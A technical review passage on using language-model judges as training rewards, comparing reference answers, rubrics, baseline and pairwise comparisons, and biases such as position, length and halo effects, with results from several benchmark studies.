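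A second set of runs shows how much the reference answer contributed. The policy was trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All three rubric rewards used implicit aggregation.

| Reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain 1–10 rating | 23.9% |
| Reference-guided 1–10 rating | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference | 35.9% |
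| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference added 7.8 points to the plain rating. A rubric added 8.1 points even when its writer had no reference, and giving the writer a reference added another 3.9. No run gave the judge both a rubric and a reference, so the results don't show whether a judge with a good rubric would still gain from seeing the reference.

Differences of about a point in the table could be noise, since Gunjal and colleagues report 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another for what appears to be the same setup. The 3.9-point gain from adding a reference is more convincing, but it also depends on which model writes the rubrics. In a related comparison without references, o3-mini's rubrics led to a score of 32.4% and GPT-4o's to 34.2%, a difference about half as large as the gain from a reference.

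Gunjal and colleagues also trained the policy to imitate expert answers, and it scored only 20.4%. For this model, expert answers were more useful for grading its attempts than as examples to imitate.

The same judge, gpt-4o-mini, gave the training rewards and graded the reported evaluation. A policy that had learned to write what this particular judge scores highly would therefore have kept that advantage in the evaluation. All five rewards came from this judge, so the problem affects the comparison between them less than it affects the scores themselves. HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, which may favour a policy trained on rubrics. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so its scores depend much less on the judge, and the gain there was much smaller.

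In another test, which measured the judges directly, Gunjal and colleagues had a model write a worse version of each of 3,027 practitioner-approved medical answers. Rubrics helped judges of every size pick the better version, and rubrics written from reference answers helped more than those written without them. But the references were probably the same approved answers. If so, the test partly measures whether an answer satisfies a rubric written from that same answer.

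Two of their published rubrics show how differently a writer can use a reference. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The reference calculates 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends starting cautiously with about 150, and the rubric makes "about 150 mEq" an essential criterion. A response that recommended another defensible dose would fail that criterion. In a chemistry example, the reference is one sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria restates that sentence. The model drew the other six from the question and its own knowledge. One of them requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", a word in the question that is probably a mistake for "emulsifiers".

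### Wrong references

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the reference answer is faulty. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations. Experts marked 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect, and the researchers used kappa to measure how well LLM judges agreed with the experts.

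GPT-4o's own answers worked well as references when they were right. When picking the correct response from a pair, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but only 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. Human references restored much of the lost agreement and let a much smaller judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, outperform GPT-4o judging without references.

Krumdick and colleagues then compared different references on the questions that GPT-4o could answer:

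| Reference shown to the judge | Agreement with experts (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by experts | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Taken from another question | 0.50 |
| Edited by a person to be wrong | 0.21 |

Checked answers from GPT-4o gave most of the benefit of human-written ones, so a reference's correctness matters more than whether a person wrote it. A wrong reference was much worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 GPT-4-written references that came with the MT-Bench questions and found 15 that were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

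Good references take a long time to produce. Each finance question and its reference took about an hour to write, clean and check. At that rate, 5,000 training prompts would take about two and a half years of full-time work. A developer might instead generate references with a model and have experts check them, which should be quicker, though Krumdick and colleagues don't report how much time it saves.

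Even a correct reference helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones. The judge had to mark whether a response agreed with the reference, so a response that gave the replacement answer should have passed. When the replacement was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that rejected every response would score 50%, and the most common error was rejecting responses that matched the replacement.

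The judges' own beliefs explain most of this. A judge's accuracy hardly changed when the false reference matched what it already believed. Larger models were not consistently better, and neither detailed instructions nor worked examples solved the problem. Reasoning models did far better. On the same science questions, Qwen-3-30B's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but the version that reasons before answering fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. These results suggest that the weakness is much smaller in the stronger models, although Lee and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of LLM judges.

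Plausible false references usually caused smaller drops than random ones, so judges followed them more often. That fits Krumdick and colleagues' result, since their wrong references kept the style of the originals and changed only the content. A fluent reference with a mistake in one step can lead to a wrong score, even if the judge may ignore an absurd reference.

References may matter less when the judge already has good criteria. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, compared three newer judges with human scores on separate criteria for 48 tasks. A prompt with the expert reference did about as well as one without it. A version that also asked for step-by-step reasoning did worse than either.

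### Criteria from the differences between excellent responses

One reference can show what a good response contains, but not what would make a good response better. A different research team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that this second kind of information matters most in training. Reinforcement learning often balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy with the best balance is

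$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The reward is in the exponent, so high-scoring responses gain far more probability than the rest. With $\beta=0.2$, training makes a response that scores 1.0 about 12 times more likely relative to one that scores 0.5, because $e^{0.5/0.2}\approx 12$.

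Errors at the top of the scale therefore do the most damage. Suppose a rubric ranks the worse half of responses correctly but reverses the order of the better half. Its highest score then goes to a response of middling quality. As the penalty weakens, the policy concentrates on such responses and ends up winning only about half of its comparisons with the starting model. If the rubric instead reverses only the worse half, the policy still learns to write the best responses.

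Checklists are often worst at distinguishing between strong responses, so Zhang and colleagues use such responses to refine theirs. They have GPT-4.1 write a first rubric from the prompt alone, then show it two strong responses and ask for changes to the rubric that would tell them apart. In the full method, they score a pool of responses with the current rubric, use the top two to revise it, and repeat. The judge that scores the policy's responses sees only the finished rubric.

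In one of their examples, two responses to a medical question correctly diagnose a blood clot behind the eye, and both score 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then adds a 2-point criterion for saying that the patient needs urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and a 1-point criterion for noting that other cranial nerves may be affected. After these and other changes, the first response scores 25 out of 27 and the second 22.

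To test the method, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts. They compared pairs of "good" responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with pairs of "great" responses from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also drew great responses from a pool of 16 models. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the model they trained to Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size.

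| Material for the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The results for finance and general prompts followed the same pattern. In longer runs, policies trained on the simpler rubrics improved early and then got worse. Policies trained on the fullest rubrics also got worse, but much later.

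A separate check supports the explanation, though not perfectly. On pairs of strong responses, the prompt-only rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, counting ties as errors. Using four great pairs raised agreement to 49.2%. Adding variety improved training but lowered agreement slightly, to 47.9%. Agreement remained much higher on weaker responses, at about 70%.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the win rates, so that differences between two models' preferences wouldn't distort the comparison. As a result, the win rates partly measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's own preferences. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because they are based on physicians' criteria.

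Two excellent responses can also differ without one being better. In the medical example, only the second response explains how infection spreads through the facial veins, but the revised rubric gives no credit for this. The rubric depends on which differences GPT-4.1 turns into criteria. For condolence notes B and D, it could add a criterion that rewards the joke in D or one that forbids it, and either would break a tie. Zhang and colleagues left creative writing out of the general prompts they selected by hand because a request for a bedtime story, for example, has many good answers, none objectively better than the others.

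### When good answers differ

The main objection to references is that a judge comparing a response with one good answer may penalise a good answer of another kind. The risk is greatest in creative or emotional writing. For example, a judge that marks note D against the gentle reference about the bike could take 3 points off for D's chess joke, although the friend might prefer D.

The penalty would build up during training. If half the notes in a GRPO group are solemn and half are funny, and the judge scores the solemn ones higher because they resemble the reference, the policy learns to write fewer jokes. Later groups then contain fewer funny notes, so a good one is less likely to appear.

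The clearest evidence for the objection comes from *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well GPT-4's scores matched human ratings on four writing tasks. GPT-4 saw no reference, a human-written one, or an improved version of the response being graded.

| Task | No reference | Human reference | Improved response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.346 | 0.415 | 0.407 |
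| Summaries | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.336 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.380 | 0.374 | 0.379 |
| Stories | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.251 |

Seeing a human reference helped judges grade translations, where good answers resemble each other, but made them worse at grading stories, where good answers vary more. The drop on stories was much larger for a small Llama model trained as a judge, which fell from 0.257 to 0.088. The human references scored about 65 against the translations on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, but only 13 against the stories.

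*RAVEL* (2026) found the opposite on its writing tasks. When its judge had both a rubric and a high-quality reference, its preferences between complete pieces of writing matched people's 92% of the time. Agreement fell to 72% without the rubric and 56% without the reference. References also helped for filling gaps in a text, expanding it or editing it, but helped most with complete pieces, so the objection doesn't hold for every kind of open-ended writing. The difference from *RevisEval* could come from the judges, the references or how freely the writers could interpret the task, and neither study separates these causes.

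### Making references less restrictive

*RevisEval* addresses this problem by making a new reference for each response. A model improves the response while keeping its general approach, and the judge scores the original with the revision beside it. For note D, the revision might keep the chess joke and add a line of sympathy. The revision would then show what D lacks without making the joke look like a departure from the reference.

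In one of *RevisEval*'s examples, changing the reference changes the judge's choice. The instruction is to put the words "happy" and "joyful" into the correct word group. One response classifies only "happy", as an emotion, and the other answers "Emotions" for both. When the reference was GPT-4's own answer, that the words are synonyms, the judge criticised both responses for not saying so and chose the incomplete one. It chose the complete answer when given the revised reference, "Emotions".

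On AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, showing GPT-4 its own answer as a reference lowered its accuracy at picking the response people preferred from 70.9% to 67.7%. An adapted reference raised it to 72.9%. Three rounds of judging without a reference, decided by majority vote, reached 71.9%, so extra computation might explain part of the gain. On LLMBar, where one response in each pair follows the instruction precisely and the other only looks good, accuracy was 72.6% without a reference, 79.0% with an adapted one and 79.9% with an ordinary one.

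If a response takes a bad approach, an adapted reference may keep that approach and make it look acceptable. For example, the revision might improve the timing of a joke to a grieving stranger when the joke should have been removed. In GRPO, the 16 responses in a group would also have 16 different references, so a weak response with a modest revision could score as well as a strong one with an ambitious revision. *RevisEval* measures agreement with people, not what happens when a policy trains on the scores.

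A designer could also use several references, for example by adding D to the reference about the bike, scoring each new note against both and keeping the higher mark. A note would then only have to succeed in one of the two ways. The closest evidence is that *Chasing the Tail* found a gain from varied responses, but it used those responses to write the criteria and didn't show them to the judge. It therefore doesn't show that a judge with several references would be fairer to an unusual story. A judge may also still mark down a good note that resembles neither reference.

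The easiest response is to tell the judge that the reference is only one possible answer. Gunjal and colleagues gave the rubric writer a similar warning, that the reference is only guidance and isn't necessarily exhaustive. But they didn't test the instructions without that warning, and the bicarbonate rubric still made the reference's dose essential. They told their reference-guided judge nearly the opposite, to use the reference as a benchmark. Lee and colleagues found that instructions didn't stop judges from ignoring references. That is a different problem, but it is a reason to doubt that instructions would stop judges from relying on references too much.

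A designer can check for the problem before training by collecting notes in several styles that people rate equally highly and having the judge score each one with and without the reference. If D's score falls from 8 to 5 when the reference is present and an equally good solemn note stays at 8, the reference is causing the judge to penalise D's style. She can then write criteria that both notes could meet and keep the reference out of the judge's prompt.

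## How does comparison with a baseline response work as a score?

A judge that grades against a baseline compares a response with it and decides which of the two is better, and often by how much. Unlike a reference answer, the baseline doesn't have to be good. For the condolence task, it could be this note: "I'm so sorry for your loss. Your father was a good man. Please let me know if I can do anything." The note isn't especially good, but A, B and D are all compared with it, so their scores have the same starting point. D's joke lowers its score only if the judge thinks the joke makes D worse than the baseline.

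The method is a hybrid because it combines a fixed point of comparison with a judgment of the whole response, often guided by a checklist. It also reduces some inconsistency in scoring, because a judge that is harsher than usual is also harsher on the baseline, and much of the harshness cancels out.

### Fixed baselines in benchmarks

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, compare models on 1,024 difficult requests from real chatbot users. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, reads the conversation, both responses and a checklist of 5 to 10 questions written for that request. It analyses the two responses and returns a verdict $v$, which is 1 if the tested model's response is much better, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. The score for model $X$ is the average over three baselines and all $N$ requests, multiplied by 100:

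$$\text{WB-Reward}(X)=\frac{100}{3N}\sum_{b=1}^{3}\sum_{q=1}^{N}v(X_q,b_q)$$

The checklist items carry no points of their own, so this is implicit aggregation with a second response for comparison. Lin and colleagues measured the checklist's value only on a separate 1–10 score for single responses, where removing it lowered the correlation with human rankings of the models from 0.925 to 0.905.

The three baselines, all old models now, differ widely in strength. This matters because the choice of baseline can change the ranking:

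| Model | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama-2-70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 46.3 | 59.3 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | −19.0 | 31.9 | 50.2 | 21.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −20.4 | 34.3 | 46.3 | 20.1 |
| Gemma-2B | −87.8 | −73.6 | −60.8 | −74.1 |

Claude 3 Opus scores 2.4 points higher than Llama-3-70B when Haiku is the baseline, but 3.9 points lower when Llama-2 is. Some of this could be noise. The baselines were compared with each other, once in each role, and each pair of scores should be equal in size and opposite in sign, but the sizes differ by 1.5 to 2.2 points. For example, GPT-4 Turbo scored 45.3 against Haiku, while Haiku scored −46.9 against GPT-4 Turbo. The 3.9-point gap is well above that range. Averaging over three baselines makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but requires three times as many comparisons.

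Arena-Hard, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, uses a single strong baseline. In the original version this was an early GPT-4. The judge writes its own answer to each of 500 prompts before rating its preference between the two responses on a five-point scale. It sees every pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. Li and colleagues then fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and predicts its chance of beating the baseline $b$:

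$$P(i\text{ beats }b)=\frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_b}}$$

Arena-Hard's confidence intervals separated 87.4% of pairs among 20 leading models of the time, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench, which rates responses one at a time. The comparison with a baseline doesn't explain the whole difference, because Li and colleagues also selected harder prompts and used more of them. A second version of Arena-Hard followed in 2025 with new prompts and newer baselines.

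### Scoring both texts on the same criteria

DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 benchmark of long research reports, uses a method called RACE that keeps the criteria in the score. For each task, a language model sets weights for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, and writes weighted criteria under each. The judge reads the new report beside a fixed reference report and marks both on every criterion. If $S$ is a report's weighted total, the score is

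$$\frac{S_{\text{new}}}{S_{\text{new}}+S_{\text{ref}}}$$

The reference report serves as a baseline that a new report can beat. The new report's score is its average mark divided by the sum of both reports' average marks, so a report as good as the reference scores 0.5. If the new report averages 9 out of 10 and the reference averages 6, the score is 9/15, or 0.6. The score stays the same if the judge marks both reports 10% higher, but it falls to 10/17, or about 0.59, if the judge adds a point to both.

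When the reference report is good, better reports can score only slightly higher than it does. If the reference gets 8 out of 10, a perfect report scores 10/18, or 0.56, so all the reports that beat the reference fall between 0.50 and 0.56.

### When the policy always wins

A fixed baseline becomes less useful in training as the policy improves. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the policy wins with probability $p$, the variance of the verdict is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the policy wins half the time and 0.0475 when it wins 95% of the time. Eventually whole groups of responses get the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. The last column assumes that the verdicts are independent.

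| Win rate | Variance of the verdict | Chance that all 16 responses win |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.002% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 3% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 44% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 85% |

The remaining variation may also be mostly error. If the judge picks the wrong response in 5% of comparisons, a policy whose responses are always better than the baseline still shows a win rate of 95%, and every recorded loss is a mistake. Standard GRPO magnifies these mistakes when it divides by the group's standard deviation, which puts a single loss among 16 responses 3.9 standard deviations below average.

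Benchmarks have the same problem. In the Bradley–Terry model, $p(1-p)$ is also the rate at which the win rate rises with a model's strength. For the same precision, measuring the strength of a model that wins 95% of the time takes about five times as many comparisons as measuring one that wins half. A baseline is equally uninformative when it is far too strong or far too weak for the model being measured. On the first Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo had already reached 82.6%, while Gemma-2B won 3.0%.

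Graded verdicts delay saturation because they still separate "slightly better" from "much better" when every response wins. Replacing the baseline is the more lasting solution. For example, a developer could take a new baseline from the current policy whenever the win rate passes 70%. Scores from before and after the change aren't comparable, so she would also need to test the policy against the first baseline occasionally to see whether it is still improving.

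### A baseline from the same group

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, replace the baseline for every group. They had considered using a good response from an earlier round, but the policy improved so much during training that an old response soon became too weak. They instead pick one of the policy's current responses to the prompt at random and compare the whole group with it. Their judge writes principles suited to the two texts, criticises both and gives each a score from 0 to 10. A response gets +1 if it scores higher than the random pick and −1 otherwise:

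$$\hat{A}_i=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } S_i>S_{\text{ref}}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The training algorithm uses this number directly, without subtracting a group average, because a baseline picked at random from the group should beat about half of the other responses. In any one group, though, the baseline may be unusually good or bad. Jia and colleagues discard a group of 16 if 13 or more of its verdicts are the same. If the judge ranked the responses consistently, this would happen in about two groups out of five.

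They compared this method with GRPO training on an ordinary reward model, starting from the same untuned model. On their own set of writing requests, the comparison method scored 3.84 and the reward model 2.83. The pairwise judge had predicted human preferences between pieces of creative writing less accurately than the reward model (57.5% against 64.7%), so a judge's accuracy on a test set is not enough to predict how well it works in training. But the two runs differed in both the judge and the training algorithm, and the scores came from an evaluator that the same team had trained. Human raters saw a smaller difference between two other models, which had started from a version already tuned to follow instructions. They preferred the comparison-trained model on 28 requests and the other model on 18, and rated the two about equal on 120.

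A baseline from the same group also can't reveal a fault the whole group shares. If all 16 condolence notes leave out the father, about half of them still get +1. A check outside the comparison, such as a gate, has to catch the omission.

### Criteria written for each pair

Much the same team added such a component in a later system called OpenRS. As Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Rubric System*, the judge first lists how two responses differ, then writes weighted criteria that address those differences, following general guidelines that the developers can edit. It compares the responses on each criterion $k$ with a verdict $v_k$ from −2 to 2, and a program averages the verdicts:

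$$s_{ij}=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

For notes A and B, the judge might write "conveys feeling" with weight 3 and "offers specific help" with weight 2. If A is much worse on the first and much better on the second, its score is (3 × −2 + 2 × 2)/5 = −0.4, and B wins. In training, each response's opponent again comes from its own group. The reward adds a term for requirements that a program can check:

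$$R_i=s_{i,\text{ref}}+\gamma\sum_{c}\phi_c(o_i)$$

Here $\phi_c(o_i)$ is +1 if response $o_i$ meets requirement $c$ and −1 if it doesn't, and $\gamma$ sets how much these checks count.

On four benchmarks of human preferences and correct answers, this judge picked the better response 89.4% of the time on average, compared with 86.1% for a version that scored each response separately. Listing the differences accounts for part of the lead. Without that step, accuracy was 87.5%, even though the judge still saw both responses.

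The training results are more mixed. Averaged over five tests, a model trained with OpenRS scored 71.3, compared with 69.4 for one trained on single-response scores and 68.4 for one trained on an ordinary reward model. Nearly three quarters of the gain over the reward model comes from JudgeMark, a test of how well a model grades creative writing, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score fell slightly, from 82.2 to 81.2, on EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding and is the closest of the five to writing condolence notes. Jia and colleagues trained only one policy model, so differences of a point may be due to chance.

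### Preferences that go in circles

Pair-specific criteria can also produce contradictory results. Suppose the judge decides each comparison by the main difference between the two responses. It chooses A over B based on the offer of help, B over D based on the joke, and D over A based on warmth. Each verdict is reasonable, but together the preferences are intransitive, so no ranking fits all three.

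If the baseline is picked at random, the reward then depends on which response is picked. Training favours D over B if the baseline is A, A over D if it is B, and B over A if it is D. Judges that use one fixed rubric can also have circular preferences when they weigh its criteria differently for different pairs.

A benchmark with a single baseline can't detect intransitive preferences, because it never compares the other models with each other, but they can still affect its scores. The reversal between Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B is the kind of result they produce. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each model's strength is a single number, and no such numbers could put Opus ahead with one baseline and behind with another. Before any correction for length, scores against Haiku, WildBench's middle baseline, correlated best with human rankings (0.974 over 14 models, against 0.965 and 0.961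 for the other two baselines). We would expect this from the saturation argument, because most models are closest to even with a middling opponent, but the differences are very small.

### Comparing every pair

The most thorough way to avoid depending on one baseline is to use all the responses as baselines. Another team, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, has the judge compare every response in a group of eight with every other, separately for each criterion. A win counts 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0. The win rate of response $i$ on criterion $k$ is

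$$M_{ik}=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}z_{ijk}$$

where $z_{ijk}$ is the result against response $j$ and $G$ is the size of the group. If A, B and D go in a circle, each wins one comparison out of two and gets 0.5, so training favours none of them. The average win rate in a group is always 0.5, so the policy can't outgrow its opponents.

The method then gives more weight to criteria that separate the current responses and don't duplicate each other, and balances these weights against the rubric's own. The final step replaces the weighted sum. It takes the best and worst results that any response achieved on each criterion, and measures how far each response is from both:

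$$r_i=\frac{D_i^-}{D_i^++D_i^-}$$

$D_i^+$ is the distance from the best results and $D_i^-$ is the distance from the worst. Suppose the results on two criteria range from 0 to 1, with no weights or rescaling. A response with 0.7 on both scores 0.70. A response with 1.0 and 0.4 has the same average but scores 0.64, because distance penalises one large shortfall more than two small ones. Among weak responses, the uneven one scores higher instead.

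A model trained this way averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks. Replacing the win rates with separate scores for each response, with the rest of the method unchanged, lowered the average to 57.9. Using a plain weighted average of the win rates gave 59.8. Most of the gain from comparing responses came on AlpacaEval 2 (13.0 points) and Arena-Hard v2 (4.3), which also score a model by comparing its responses with a baseline's. The gains on WildBench and WritingBench were 1.4 and 1.9 points. A single model served as judge in both training and testing, which may inflate the gains.

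Comparing every pair of responses takes much more computation than scoring each response once. Eight responses make 28 pairs, so with about four criteria, each group takes 112 calls to the judge instead of eight. Over the whole training run, the judge processed 2.00 billion tokens instead of 0.07 billion. Judging all the criteria in one call per pair reduced the total to 0.52 billion, and the average score fell only to 62.2. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the group size, reaching 120 for a group of 16.

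### Which response comes first

Judges can favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Jia and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, 1,000 pairs of texts in both orders while preparing data for Writing-Zero. Claude gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time, even though each text came first equally often. It agreed with the human preference in both orders for only about half of the pairs.

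They trained their own judge on pairs in both orders until it chose the first text about half the time. That removes the average bias, but the order can still decide every close comparison. Judging each pair in both orders is safer. Arena-Hard counts both verdicts, so contradictory ones roughly cancel. OpenRS records a tie if the verdicts disagree.

The number of such ties shows how often order matters. With its largest Qwen judge, OpenRS declared 6 to 11% of pairs tied on three benchmarks and 20% on a set of real users' preferences in Chinese. In training, the share began at about 30% and rose to 45% by step 70, because responses from the same policy resemble each other more than benchmark pairs do. Nearly half of the comparisons then contributed no preference, although each required two calls. Judging each pair in only one order would have required fewer calls, but would have turned many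 of those ties into rewards based on position.

### Correcting for length

Judges also tend to prefer longer responses, so a wordy model can beat a concise baseline without being better, and a policy can learn to exploit this. Lin and colleagues correct for this by calling the result a tie if the winner is only slightly better and is longer by more than a set number of characters. With a margin of 500, a 1,200-character note that slightly beats a 600-character one gets 0 instead of 0.5, but a "much better" verdict stands whatever the length.

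The correction made little difference to how well WildBench's average score agreed with human rankings. The correlation rose from 0.973 to 0.976 across 14 models and stayed at 0.984 for the top six. Most of those models weren't trained to win this comparison, so the correction could have a larger effect in training.

AlpacaEval 2 instead uses a regression to estimate how often a model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. A small Llama model tuned on preferences won 40.5% of its comparisons, and Claude 3 Opus won 29.1%. The correction raised these rates to 44.7% and 40.5%, which narrowed the Llama model's lead from 11.4 points to 4.2, whereas WildBench's comparisons put Opus ahead. For the top six models, the correction raised the correlation with human rankings from 0.865 to 0.892, but across all 14 it made almost no difference.

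## Does scoring items and overall quality together distort either?

A judge that favours long responses may also score them higher on criteria unrelated to length, such as whether a condolence note offers help. This is the halo effect, and hybrid rubrics are especially exposed to it because the same judge often scores the items and the whole response together. An overall impression can affect the item verdicts, as when a judge rates note B so highly that it credits the note with an offer of help that isn't there. The item verdicts can also affect the overall mark. A judge that has just passed note A on all four items may give it 8/10, although it would have given 4/10 if asked only for an overall mark.

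Suppose carryover moves the overall mark a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the mark the judge would have given on its own, $s_g$, to the item score $s_r$:

$$s_g'=(1-\lambda)\,s_g+\lambda\,s_r$$

At $\lambda=1$, the overall mark equals the item score, and Weng and colleagues' reward equals $s_r$ for any $\alpha$. Much less carryover can still reverse a ranking. At $\alpha=1$, B's reward exceeds A's by $0.1-0.4\lambda$, so A ranks higher when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25.

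Leakage is harder to notice because the better note can still get the higher total. If the judge wrongly gives B partial credit for help and wrongly decides that A contains stock phrases, B, the better note, still scores 0.85 on the items to A's 0.8. But a designer who reads the log will look for stock phrases that A doesn't contain.

### Cadets and a Belgian lecturer

Thorndike (1920) examined officers' ratings of 137 aviation cadets. Ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. He thought such correlations were too high and too even for such different qualities. He also compared officers' overall ratings of flyers with ratings of their technical skill at flying. Flying is a specialised ability, so he expected a correlation of 0.25 at most, but the average over eight raters was 0.67.

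His argument depends on that guess of 0.25, because some good qualities really are correlated. W. H. Cooper's 1981 review, "Ubiquitous Halo", distinguished true halo, the real correlation among a person's qualities, from illusory halo, the extra correlation that the rater adds. A table of ratings shows only the two combined.

An experiment can test whether an overall impression distorts judgments of individual items by changing only the impression. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian with a fairly strong accent. In one he was friendly and respectful of students. In the other he was cold, and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Students rated how much they liked him on an eight-point scale, averaging 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the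 cold one. Most of the warm group found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the cold group found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, but very few of the cold group did.

He might have smiled more in the warm interview, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both recordings to another 34 students with the sound off. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions, so what he said must have changed the original ratings.

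The students didn't notice the effect. Most of those Nisbett and Wilson asked said that how much they liked the instructor hadn't influenced their other ratings. Students who saw the cold interview tended to believe the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. A rater's own account is therefore poor evidence of whether a halo effect occurred.

Later work also cast doubt on simple measures of halo. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the real correlation among qualities (true halo) varied widely, but only extreme differences in true halo reliably changed the correlations among their ratings. Another paper titled *The Halo Effect* had 125 Israeli managers rate good and poor colleagues, and found that four common measures of halo responded differently to the same changes. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*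 proposed a moratorium on using such measures as outcomes in applied research, because researchers couldn't separate true halo from illusory halo.

Carryover from items to the overall mark is harder to study in people, because an overall judgment should depend on the parts. But it complicates the borderline regression method in clinical examinations. If an examiner lets the checklist total guide her global rating, the regression line will show a clear upward slope even when the checklist omits what she values.

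### Scores that influence later scores

A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so when a judge gives several scores in one answer, the early scores can affect the later ones. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) had GPT models score summaries for four qualities in one output. Summaries that had just received more than 5 for one quality averaged much higher on the next than summaries that had received exactly 5. Some of that difference is legitimate, since good summaries tend to be good in several ways, but the effect was large enough to harm performance. Moving coherence to a different place in the scoring order also changed the coherence scores. Hu and colleagues (2024) reported a related problem, in which judges confuse one criterion with another.

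Those models are obsolete, but some newer ones are also sensitive to scores in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave eight models 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a score supposedly from an earlier evaluation, which was really a random number below the pass mark of 4. This lowered the scores from seven of the eight models, by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. The average drop was much larger for creative writing (0.28) than for code review (0.05).

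In a closer look at selected models and tasks, the size of the earlier score made little difference as long as it was below the pass mark. This suggests the judges reacted mainly to being told that the text had failed before. The prompt also included an attempt number, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score.

Unlike these random scores, item verdicts concern the text being marked and are usually informative. The experiment therefore shows only that an earlier evaluation may influence a judge even when it is irrelevant. If the same happens with hybrid rubrics, a single "unmet" written before the overall mark could lower B's mark by more than the missing offer of help deserves.

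### One call or several

Scoring each criterion in a separate call keeps the judge's other verdicts out of its context. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested this on practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, which has five sub-scores. Raw correlations between sub-scores can't measure halo, because strong writers do well on most of them. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each sub-score from the essay's general quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty, and then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. Unexpectedly high scores from a judge for both grammar and argument on the same essay, for example, count towards halo.

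When twelve judges gave all five sub-scores in one call, this leftover correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Scoring each criterion in its own call reduced the median for the six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six. Sunkavalli did not preregister this test and treats it as exploratory.

The halo estimates don't establish whether people or models show more halo, because the human values depend heavily on which scores the statistical model is fitted to. On two sets of English essays, trained human raters showed as much halo as the judges or more. The judges' median values were 0.19 and 0.37, while the human raters' values were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. But when Sunkavalli fitted the model to the human scores alone, the same raters' values fell to between 0 and 0.26. The comparison of one call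 with several is more reliable because it uses the same judges and essays.

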